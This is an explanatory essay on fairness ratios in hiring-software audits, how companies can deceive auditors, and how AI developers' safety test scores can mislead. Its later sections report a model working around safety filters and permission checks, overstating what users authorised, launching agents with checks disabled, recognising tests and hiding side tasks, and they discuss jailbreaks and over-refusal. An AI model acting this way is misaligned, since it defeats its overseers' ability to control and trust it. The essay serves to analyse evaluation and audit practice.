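Alexandra Chouldechova published this relationship in 2017 to explain a dispute over COMPAS, software that US courts used to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica had reported that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as white defendants. The software's maker replied that a high rating meant about the same chance of reoffending in either group. Both claims could be true because the two groups had different recorded reoffending rates. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan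 proved a similar result for tools that give scores. A score can be both calibrated and balanced in its errors only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

Requiring equal selection rates as well makes the conflict worse. A tool that advances 80% of capable applicants and 20% of the rest in every group will advance a higher share of whichever group has a higher share of capable applicants. The four-fifths rule allows some difference in selection rates. If 40 people in group B were capable, version 1 would advance 44 people from that group, for a ratio of 0.88, and would pass the rule with equal error rates. The conflict is severe only when the groups' base rates are far apart.

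Employers also rarely have the data to calculate the second and third measures. They don't find out how the people they rejected would have done, and they usually judge who is "capable" by a manager's rating, which may itself be biased. The selection-rate ratio can be calculated from only two counts for each group, which is partly why regulators like it.

### Where to measure, and whom to count

A company can still choose which stage of hiring those two counts cover. Suppose it hires 30% of applicants from one group and 50% from another, a ratio of 0.60. The software that does the first screening passes 80% of the first group and 90% of the second, a ratio of 0.89. The screening therefore meets the four-fifths rule even though the whole process fails it. Of the applicants who pass the screening, the company hires 37.5% from the first group and 55.6% from the second, a ratio of 0.675. Multiplying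 the ratios for the two stages gives the overall 0.60. A company with three stages could meet the rule at each one with a ratio of 0.85 and still have an overall ratio of only 0.61.

Pass rates and rejection rates both describe the screening result correctly, but the gap between groups looks worse in rejection rates. If 80% of one group and 90% of the other pass, the software rejects 20% of the first group and 10% of the second, so applicants from the first group are twice as likely to be rejected at that stage.

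A company can also raise its ratio by changing who applies, without changing how the software treats applicants. In the earlier table, version 1 has a ratio of 0.64. If 40 of the 80 people in group B who couldn't do the job had never applied, the same software would have advanced 24 of the remaining 60, or 40%, and the ratio would be 0.80. A clearer job advertisement might do this legitimately, but a company might also do it on purpose by telling weak candidates from that group not to apply.

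### Small, merged and missing groups

With ten applicants in each group, choosing five from one and four from the other gives a ratio of 0.80, and choosing five and three gives 0.60, so one person can decide whether the employer passes. If a tool picks half of all applicants regardless of group, and there are 20 in each, luck alone will produce a ratio below 0.80 about 46% of the time. With 2,000 in each group, this would almost never happen. Chance can therefore make a fair small employer fail the test or a biased one pass.

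The obvious remedy, merging small groups into larger ones, can hide disparities. Suppose the most favoured group has a selection rate of 50%. A second group has 100 applicants and a rate of 45%, and a third has 50 applicants and a rate of 30%. Their ratios to the most favoured group's rate are 0.90 and 0.60. Merged, they have 60 selected applicants out of 150, a rate of 40% and a ratio of 0.80. Merging can hide a disparity completely if it runs in opposite directions within the merged groups. If a tool selects 40% of white men, 60% of white women, 60% of Black men and 40% of Black women, with equal numbers of each, the ratio is 1.00 by sex and 1.00 by race, but 0.67 for Black women compared with white women.

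Many applicants also decline to give their sex or race. Gerchick and colleagues suggest showing the effect by working out how high or low a group's rate could be. If a is the number of applicants known to belong to the group, s is the number of those selected, and x is the number of applicants whose group is unknown, then:

s/(a + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x)/(a + x)

If 45 of the 100 applicants known to belong to a group were selected, and the group of another 50 applicants is unknown, the group's selection rate could be anywhere from 30% to 63%. The lower figure assumes that all 50 belonged to this group and failed, and the upper figure that they all belonged to it and succeeded. If the most favoured group's rate stays at 50%, a published ratio of 0.90 could be as low as 0.60. The researchers recommend that auditors also report how the unknown applicants fared, which narrows the range.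 If 20 of the 50 had succeeded, then at worst only the 30 who failed belonged to this group, and the ratio could be no lower than 0.69.

### New York's experiment

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" to hire or promote must have an independent auditor examine it every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell candidates about the tool. The summary must give selection rates and ratios by sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two, along with the number of people whose category is unknown. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can comply while publishing a ratio of 0.40.

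For software that gives scores, auditors replace the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. This can be misleading because few employers interview half of their applicants. Suppose two equally large groups have bell-curve scores whose averages differ by a fifth of a standard deviation. About 54% of one group and 46% of the other score above the median, a ratio of 0.85. If the employer interviews only the top 5%, it takes about 6% of the first group and 4% of the second, so the ratio is about 0.66, but the published audit would still show 0.85.

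The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Two employers using the same software can therefore have different duties, depending on how each describes its own decisions.

*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) tested how this worked in the first months. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, for up to 30 minutes each. The final count was 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Most of the employers hire Cornell graduates, so the sample is weak evidence about restaurants or warehouses.

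An employer without a report might not use such software, might have decided that the law didn't cover it, or might have a bad result that it preferred to keep private, so the study does not show that 95% of employers were breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell which of the others were required to. Of 26 firms that answered a follow-up, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York.

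Only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 0.80, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. The researchers suspect that employers with worse results withheld them, and they have some evidence. In a companion study, people who worked for audit firms said in interviews that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, break the four-fifths rule, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.80. Employers have a financial reason to withhold bad results. The maximum fine for not posting an audit is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more, and a published audit gives plaintiffs evidence.

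Gerchick and colleagues later collected 116 audits published up to November 2024 and found at least one ratio below 0.80 in 53% of them. (Gerchick works for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns on this subject.) That share is much higher than nine in 386, but the samples differ, and the 53% is a share of audits rather than of ratios. An audit contains many ratios, and one low figure is enough to put it in the 53%. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise that nearly all its ratios were above 0.80 even if half its audits contained one below that level.

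They also found problems that the ratios themselves could not show:

- 54% of audits contained a ratio above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the rate of the most favoured group.
- 83% lacked the sex or race of some applicants, and several had more unknown applicants than known ones. Where the audits gave the number missing, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.80 in the worst case. If the missing people had the same mix of groups as the rest, that figure drops to 28%.
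- 16% of the reports used test data instead of records of real applicants. In some of these a random-number function had supplied the scores, so the results revealed nothing about the software.
- Employers can pool their records with those of other firms that use the same tool, and readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer in question.

The rules also let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Wright and colleagues found that employers omitted 20% of ratios for this reason, most of them for Indigenous groups. The exemption is meant to avoid unreliable figures, but it depends on the group's share of the data, not its size. An employer with 100,000 applicants could leave out a group of 1,900, which is plenty for a reliable rate. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) reports that employers may also exclude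 some of their historical data, such as particular time periods, if they disclose the exclusion. An employer could therefore leave out a quarter with poor results and still comply by disclosing this in a footnote.

The city's consumer and worker protection department enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. The New York State Comptroller audited its enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and concluded in December 2025 that it was "ineffective". The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) gives the main findings. The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls to the city's complaints line, and 75% of them never reached the department, so the low number of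 complaints was poor evidence that companies were complying. The department has agreed to most of the recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, interviews and demonstrations of the tools.

### Deceiving an auditor

Employers could use these gaps without breaking the rules. Researchers have also asked how much a company could hide from a competent auditor if it set out to cheat.

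*Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (Lafargue, Laurindo Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) considers a company that chooses which of its records an auditor sees. The auditor calculates the selection-rate ratio from that sample, and a regulator with access to all the records can check whether the sample is representative. The researchers trained models on seven public datasets, all with ratios well below 0.80, and selected or altered records to raise the ratio. They applied seven statistical tests that compare a sample with the full data, each at the 95% confidence level. The table gives the highest ratio they achieved without failing any test, for samples of 10% and 20% of the records.

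| What the model predicted | True ratio | Best undetected, 10% sample | Best undetected, 20% sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (Adult dataset) | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Income (newer census data) | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Employment | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Moving home | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Public insurance coverage | 0.32 | 0.35 | No improvement |
| Travel time to work | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Bank account fraud | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

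In four of the seven cases, the tests kept the company far from 0.80. Two of the other three started close to it, so a small distortion was enough. The fraud data started at 0.35, but only about 1% of its records were positive cases. When favourable or unfavourable outcomes are that rare, changing a few records can change the ratio a lot. The same risk applies to audits of hiring for very selective jobs.

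The experiment makes cheating easier in some respects, because the company knows which tests the regulator will use and can try many samples. It also makes cheating easier to detect, because the regulator has all of the company's records, which few regulators have in practice. Lafargue and colleagues recommend that auditors choose the sample themselves, make it large, and combine several kinds of test, because one kind often easily detects manipulation that another misses. Larger samples helped in every case in the table.

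A company could instead send false answers when an auditor submits test cases to its software. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, examined whether an auditor who already knows something about the task can catch this. They proved that this knowledge gives no protection if it is public, because a company that knows which answers the auditor would find plausible can always choose a set that is both plausible and fair.

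An auditor can use secretly collected applications with known outcomes to help detect false answers. Suppose the company uses version 1 of the screening software, which advances 50 people from group A and 32 from group B, and wants to report equal numbers. It must claim to have advanced 18 people from group B whom it rejected. If it picks them at random, about 17 of them will be unable to do the job, and the errors in its answers for group B will rise from 20 in 100 to about 36. The auditor can see that these answers are worse than a competent tool's should be. The chance of catching the company depends on how many answers it has to falsify and how many mistakes the auditor is willing to excuse. An auditor who tolerates an error rate of 40% will not catch this company. The auditor's data also has to be right, or the auditor will accuse honest companies.

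Neither defence helps if the company behaves honestly during the audit and changes the software afterwards. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how much damage it could do if the new version had to agree with the old one only on the cases the auditor had checked. They measure unfairness as the gap between the two groups' selection rates. To widen it, the company can advance people it used to reject from the favoured group, or reject people it used to advance from the other. If the groups are equal in size, the company can always widen the gap by at least:

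(people whose decisions could widen the gap − people audited) / size of one group

In version 1, 50 people in group A were rejected and 32 people in group B were advanced, and changing any of these 82 decisions would widen the gap. If an auditor checked 40 of them, the company could still change the other 42 and widen the gap by 42 percentage points, from 18 to 60. An auditor who picked 40 of the 200 applicants at random would typically check only about 16 of the 82.

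When Verma and colleagues tried this with real models on data about students, borrowers and defendants, larger audits reduced the manipulation but did not eliminate it. The models never did as much damage as the formula allows, because the formula assumes software that can change any answer without affecting the others. It also assumes a company that wants to be as unfair as possible, which is rare. A company is more likely to want to save money or raise accuracy and not mind if the gap grows.

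A representative sample guards against doctored records, but Verma and colleagues show that keeping the sample representative leaves an auditor fewer checks for the cases most open to later changes. Sampling the decisions the company makes after the audit would avoid much of this trade-off.

### The federal rule behind the number

The US government is abandoning disparate impact, the legal theory that gave the ratio its force. Under this theory, an employer can break the law with a requirement that looks neutral but excludes far more of one group than another, unless the requirement is related to the job. The Supreme Court accepted the theory in 1971, and Congress wrote it into employment law in 1991.

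An executive order of April 2025 was meant to end this kind of enforcement. Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) describes it as directing the EEOC to remove disparate-impact claims from its work, which makes it hard for the agency to act against hiring technology that discriminates unintentionally. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel went further, telling the EEOC in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that its guidelines, including those of 1978, are unconstitutional. Under the Office's reading, an employer need only show that a requirement rationally serves a valid business purpose. A person who sues must show that this particular requirement caused the disparity and that an equally effective alternative would cause less.

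The EEOC plans to rescind its part of the 1978 guidelines. In July 2026 the National Law Review reported that the agency expected to issue a final rule in November that would take effect in January 2027. The EEOC (2026) also proposed in July to stop requiring the workforce reports whose sex and race categories New York's audits use.

None of this repeals the 1991 law. Constangy's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026), a law firm's advice to employers, warns that liability for disparate impact will outlast the guidelines, so workers can still sue. Local Law 144 is also still in force. An employer with a ratio of 0.60 now has less reason to fear federal enforcement, which may make it slightly more willing to publish the figure, or less inclined to calculate it at all.

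### Whether one blunt ratio is better than none

Wright and colleagues make a good case for a legal minimum, even one that is "fundamentally arbitrary and blunt". Under New York's law, an employer with a ratio of 0.75 gains nothing by publishing it and gives potential litigants evidence. Even a ratio of 0.85 doesn't guarantee safety. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise against publishing, and many employers seem to have kept quiet. A clear minimum, together with some legal protection for those who meet it, would give employers a reason to measure and improve. It would also be easy to check, since anyone with the counts could repeat the calculation, whereas error rates depend on facts about rejected applicants that nobody has.

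The Office of Legal Counsel makes the best case against requiring employers to reach a ratio. It argues that they can do so most easily by treating people differently because of their race, which the law also forbids. Its main example is New Haven, Connecticut, which discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done better than others and the city feared a disparate-impact claim. The Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that discarding the results was unlawful discrimination. Version 3 of the screening software shows the same danger, because it reaches 0.80 by advancing 22 people from group B who can't do the job. The Office adds that almost every requirement affects some group more than another, and that a low ratio doesn't show why.

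Former EEOC leaders dispute the legal argument. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, they argue that the Justice Department relies heavily on an opinion by Justice Scalia in the New Haven case that no other justice joined, and that the Court has long treated the bans on intentional discrimination and disparate impact as compatible. The 1978 guidelines never made a low ratio unlawful in itself, since an employer could defend its test by showing that it predicted job performance. The Office of Legal Counsel considers that defence too burdensome because it requires between 19 and 34 "essential" items of documentation, depending on the type of study.

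The two sides disagree less about the ratio than about what should follow from it. Even the Office of Legal Counsel accepts statistics as one piece of evidence of intentional discrimination. New York never set a minimum ratio, so its experience can't show whether one would work. It does show that a ratio is of little use while employers can decide whether the law covers them and the rules let them leave out groups and periods. A minimum would give employers more reason to use these choices, so lawmakers would need to specify which hiring stage, groups and data the ratio must cover before setting a threshold. A ratio below 0.80 would then be a reasonable trigger for a closer look at a hiring process, including whether its requirements predict good work, but a poor basis for concluding that the employer discriminated.

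## Safety test scores

Employers calculate the selection-rate ratio from decisions about real applicants. Most safety scores come from tests that a developer runs before it releases a model, so the developer chooses the questions, the grader and the number of attempts as well as the formula. Current system cards contain five main kinds of number:

| Metric | Definition | What a low figure suggests |
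|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Share of attempts to draw forbidden output from a model that succeed | Attackers find the safeguards hard to beat |
| Harmful-compliance rate | Share of harmful requests that the model carries out, usually when the tester simply asks | The model turns down most ordinary misuse |
| Wrongful-refusal rate | Share of harmless requests that the model refuses | Legitimate users get their answers |
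| Rate of deceptive or unauthorised behaviour | Share of answers or tasks in which the model misleads people or does something they did not permit | The model keeps to its instructions |
| Dangerous-capability score | Result on tasks that would help someone cause serious harm, compared with a threshold | The model would be of little use to an attacker even without safeguards |

Companies often publish the share of requests that the model handled safely rather than the share it handled unsafely. A drop from 98% to 96% looks small, although the failure rate has doubled.

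### One attempt or a hundred

Suppose testers get past a chatbot's safeguards in 1% of attempts. Someone who badly wants instructions for a weapon won't stop after one. If every attempt has the same chance p of succeeding, and no attempt affects another, then:

chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^n

For p = 1% and n = 100, this gives 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The same formula gives:

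| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99.4% | Over 99.9% |

Two companies that report attack success rates of 1% and 63% may have equally good safeguards, if the first reports the rate for a single attempt and the second reports the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds. Repeated attempts help an attacker in the same way that repeated runs help a company that publishes only its best score, because only the best result matters.

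Real attempts are rarely independent, however. If two requests out of a hundred get through half the time and the other 98 never do, the average is still 1%. A hundred attempts at each request would almost certainly get those two through and none of the others, so the rate would rise to only 2%. An attacker who learns from each failure might do better than 63%. The formula doesn't show which case applies, so a developer needs to run the repeated attempts and publish the rate for several values of n.

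A result of zero needs the same care. If the true rate is 1%, testers still have about a 5% chance of seeing no success in 300 attempts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September, reports that the company has "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1. A jailbreak is a trick for getting past a model's safeguards. How reassuring this finding is depends on how many people tried, how long they spent and how skilled they were.

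### Questions and graders

The choice of test questions can change a score as much as the number of attempts can. Suppose a developer tests its model on 800 blunt harmful requests and 200 disguised ones, and the model refuses all the blunt requests but answers 20 of the disguised ones. The harmful-compliance rate is 2%. If the developer adds 1,000 blunt requests the next year and the model refuses them all, the rate falls to 1%, even though disguised requests work as well as before.

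In Anthropic's tests, whether Mythos 5.1 looked safer than its predecessor, Mythos 5, could depend on the test conditions. The new model gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, but it did about as well as Mythos 5 in longer conversations. It did better on both kinds of test on Anthropic's own website, where the company puts standing safety instructions ahead of the user's words.

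Staff can't read tens of thousands of answers, so developers commonly use another language model as the grader. Its mistakes matter most when real failures are rare. Suppose a model gives 100 harmful answers in 10,000, a true rate of 1%. The grader catches 90 of them and also wrongly flags 1% of the 9,900 harmless answers, which adds 99. The reported rate is 1.9%, and more than half of the "failures" are harmless. In general:

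reported rate = true rate × s + (1 − true rate) × f

where s is the share of harmful answers that the grader catches and f is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. If the developer then halves the true rate to 0.5%, the reported rate falls only to 1.4%, so a large improvement looks like a modest one. A lenient grader has the opposite fault. With no false alarms and half the harmful answers missed, it would report 0.5% for the original model. Anyone who has people check a random sample of the grader's decisions can estimate s and f and correct the figure:

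true rate = (reported rate − f) / (s − f)

A developer that changes its grader between two models without making this correction can't tell how much of the change came from the model.

### The price of refusing

A chatbot that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so that figure means little without the wrongful-refusal rate. Anthropic reported in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), its June launch announcement, that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average and would sometimes catch harmless requests. That figure covers all triggers, some of which were presumably correct. But dangerous requests are rare, so most triggers could still be wrong. If one session in 1,000 is dangerous and the safeguards block it along with 49 harmless ones, 98% of the blocked sessions are harmless.

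According to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% by August to reduce these false alarms, while still blocking work such as virology and toxicology. On the same traffic, 1,000 blocks would become 150. If the other 850 requests were harmless, the change helped researchers without hurting anyone, but if ten of them came from people trying to make a weapon, it was a bad change. The 85% figure fits both cases, and only an attack success rate measured on biology requests before and after the change could help distinguish them.

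A high wrongful-refusal rate can also be a deliberate and defensible choice. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filters produce fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but are still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5, a less capable model. Anthropic kept the filters more sensitive because Fable 5.1 is better at attacking computer systems.

Readers also need to check which version a company tested. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same underlying model, but Anthropic sells Fable to the public with extra filters and gives vetted users Mythos, which has looser filters. Anthropic's finding that the model "rarely over-refused" harmless requests on sensitive subjects comes from Mythos, so it is good evidence of the model's own behavior but poor evidence of how often a biology student using Fable will get a refusal.

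### Rare misbehaviour and its denominator

A model acting as an agent, running commands and using software for hours, may do harm that nobody asked for. Anthropic monitors its internal use for this and found Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, the model launched helper agents with permission checks switched off. Anthropic says these events occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and judges that the model was trying to finish the user's task, not pursuing a goal of its own.

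A completion is a single output from the model, and an agent can need many to finish one job. If a typical job took 50 completions, an event that occurred in 0.01% of completions, and never more than once per job, would occur in 0.5% of jobs, or one in 200. A manager deciding whether to give the model access to a company's servers would want the rate per job.

The rate also counts only what the monitors caught, so a monitor that misses more events produces a lower rate. The monitors found no sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a task) and no long-running deception. But Anthropic rates Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models it has tested at completing hidden side tasks without detection, and takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. The developer should therefore plant known examples of misbehaviour and publish the share that its monitors find.

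A score that combines several kinds of misbehaviour can also hide differences that matter to particular users. In Anthropic's automated audit, Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse overall than Opus 5. It went along with misuse and accepted unproven claims of authority somewhat more readily, but was less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit limits or falsely claim to have finished a task. A bank worried about fraudsters and a software firm worried about false progress reports could reasonably rank the two models differently.

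### Scores and thresholds

Developers use dangerous-capability scores to decide how strong a model's safeguards must be. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose scarcity now limits the development of new ones. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, "with some uncertainty".

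Neither definition gives a number, so somebody has to decide what score counts as passing. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) examines the system card for the next version, Mythos 5.2. Teams with relevant expertise had used the model on demanding scientific tasks, and graders estimated that reproducing their reports without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of 16 in another. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

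The time saved had nearly doubled, but the plans were still poor. Mowshowitz agrees that the model had not reached CB-2 but objects that Anthropic should make clear what higher number would have triggered it. The objection is fair, because a company that decides what a score means after seeing it can find a reason why the model falls short, and outsiders can't tell whether that reason is sound.

In a harder case from the September card, Anthropic tested how well the model could run an online influence campaign, using a "helpful-only" version trained without safeguards. The result fell within the range the company associates with its Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation, but Anthropic called it inconclusive because the test used simulated people and appeared saturated, meaning that models now score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish between them. Both reasons are sound,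 but they also applied before the test was run. If a developer doubts that a high score on a test would prove anything, it should say so in advance or use a better test.

### Before and after safeguards

A model with a harmful-compliance rate of 1% might know how to make a nerve agent and usually refuse to explain, or it might know very little chemistry. The difference matters if someone finds a new jailbreak, or steals the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) and retrains it to comply.

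*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), by Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that companies should publish safety test scores from both before and after they add safeguards. At the time, OpenAI had published both for o1, but Anthropic had reported only the scores from before safeguards for Claude 3.5, and Google only those from after for Gemini 1.5. DeepSeek had published no safety tests for R1.

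They illustrated the argument with four models that are now old. They estimated each model's ability with chemistry questions that were related to weapons but mild enough not to trigger refusals. Then they rewrote the questions as realistic dangerous requests and counted how often each model complied.

| Model | Correct on chemistry questions | Complied with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
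| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

GPT-4o and o1 look equally worrying if a report gives only knowledge scores, and o1 looks like Gemini if it gives only compliance scores. Readers who see both scores can tell that GPT-4o combined a lot of knowledge with weak refusals, and that o1's safety rested on safeguards that would offer little protection if someone stole the weights.

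Bowen and colleagues call this a proof of concept, and its limits as evidence don't weaken the case for publishing two scores. They had no access to the models without safeguards, so the first column is a proxy. They describe their cut-offs of 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance as arbitrary, and lowering the knowledge cut-off to 50% would move Claude 3.5 Sonnet into the same class as o1. The questions are multiple choice with four options, so a model that knew nothing would get about 25% by guessing. If models guess whenever they don't know, Gemini's 45% means it knew about 27% of the answers.

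"Before safeguards" also needs a definition. Anthropic now states which version it used for each test, a clear improvement on 2025. But the September card describes Mythos 5.1 as having "more permissive" safeguards in one part and none in another. Mythos still refuses many harmful requests because of its training, which the helpful-only version lacks. A company could measure the effect of its filters by comparing Fable with Mythos, and the effect of all its safeguards together by comparing Fable with the helpful-only version. The second comparison gives a closer estimate of what someone who stole the weights could achieve.

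### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

Many of the tests in system cards are benchmarks, standard sets of questions that let developers compare models. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues examined whether existing safety benchmarks measured anything distinct from general ability. They gave each of dozens of models a single capability score, based on its results on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, and checked how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched their ranking by capability.

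"Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" found that scores on many safety tests, including a popular test of truthfulness, closely tracked models' general capabilities. A developer could raise its score on such a test by training a larger model and then present the gain as progress on safety, which the paper calls safetywashing. Scores on tests of resistance to jailbreaks did not track capability in the same way, and more capable models scored as more dangerous on tests of weapons knowledge.

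A safety benchmark can be valid even if its scores correlate strongly with capability. A model that knows more medicine may give patients fewer harmful answers, which benefits them whatever the cause. But the score is then poor evidence that the company's safety work achieved anything. Suppose that among existing models, each extra point of capability goes with two extra points on a truthfulness test. If a new model gains 10 points of capability and 20 of truthfulness, its truthfulness is about what its capability would predict. If it gains 30 points of truthfulness, safety work might explain the extra 10. The models in the sample are all old now, so developers would have to recalculate the correlation for current models.

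For *Measuring What Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 expert reviewers examined whether 445 language-model benchmarks from leading research conferences supported the claims their creators made for them. Many of the benchmarks were meant to measure abstract qualities, such as "harmlessness", that had no settled definition. Only 16% of the studies used statistical tests to compare models.

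Leaving out the statistics can make a small difference between models look meaningful. Suppose one model answers 98% of 500 questions safely and another 97%. The standard error of the difference is about 1 percentage point, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 3 points in favour of the first model to 1 point in favour of the second. This is weak evidence that the first model is safer. Unclear definitions of safety are probably a worse problem, because adding questions narrows the margin of error but doesn't fix a test that measures politeness instead of harmlessness.

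The review covered published research benchmarks, while developers rely partly on private tests. Private questions are less likely to leak into training data, but nobody outside the company can judge whether they are good.

### When the model recognises the test

Language models can sometimes recognise when they are being tested, and they may behave differently when they do. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect emissions tests, but a model can recognise a test without anyone having planned it. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic acknowledges that such awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe" and lists this as a limitation of its argument.

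The effect on a score depends on how often the model recognises the test and how much its behaviour changes:

reported rate = r × a + (1 − r) × b

If a model recognises 80% of test questions as tests, and gives harmful answers to 0.1% of those but to 2% of questions it believes come from real users, the developer will report a harmful answer rate of about 0.5%. That is a quarter of the rate users would experience. If the next version recognises 95% of the test questions and is otherwise the same, the reported rate will fall by more than half, to about 0.2%, while the rate for users stays at 2%.

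Recognition could also make a model look less safe than it is, if the model treats a test as a harmless simulation and does things it would refuse to do in real use. Without an estimate of r, a reader can't tell the size or even the direction of the error.

Developers can check the reasoning a model writes before it answers for signs that it recognizes the test. But Anthropic ranks Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models it has tested at controlling what that reasoning contains. Finding no such signs is therefore weaker evidence than it would be for a model without this ability. Larger samples don't help either, because they reduce random error but not the error caused by a model recognizing the test.

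### A speed limit measured in perplexity

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes comparing models by perplexity, which measures how well they predict text and requires no grader or dangerous questions. Pachocki argues that most of a model's ability comes from pretraining, in which it learns to predict text. Developers would agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and promise not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

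Perplexity measures how surprised a model is by text it has not seen. Suppose it reads four words in turn, and the probabilities it had given to the words that actually came next were 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Multiplied together, these make 1/64. The perplexity is the fourth root of 64, about 2.8, as if the model had been choosing among 2.8 equally likely words each time. A better model that gave each word a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2, and perfect prediction gives 1. In general:

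perplexity = e^loss, where loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

In the first example the loss is 1.04. Researchers mostly use the loss, which is easy to confuse with perplexity. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a "perplexity" of roughly 0.99 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and less than 0.8 for its latest models. Those figures must be losses, since perplexity can't go below 1. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to less than about 2.2.

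The measure doesn't reach a ceiling as quickly as a test with a fixed number of questions, and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that it has stayed informative while many benchmarks became obsolete. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, soon supported it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they proposed requiring labs to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They did not suggest where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

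Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the proposal, published Anthropic's own loss curve and agreed that loss is an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The most serious is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn from rewards to solve problems and behave as assistants. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives Kaplan's comparison of four OpenAI models on Anthropic's internal index of ability:

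| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Almost the same as o1 | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |
| o3 | Higher than GPT-4.5 | 149 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's own graph also puts GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 at nearly the same level, although they were almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came after pretraining, so a limit on loss would have missed it. Pretraining has improved quickly since then, so the measure would catch more today.

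In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress a cap would miss. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, ability at a fixed perplexity rose about 52% as fast as it did among the best such models overall (95% interval 35% to 75%). If the leading companies' private models followed the same pattern, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that they would, especially once a cap gave companies a reason to put all their effort into the later stages.

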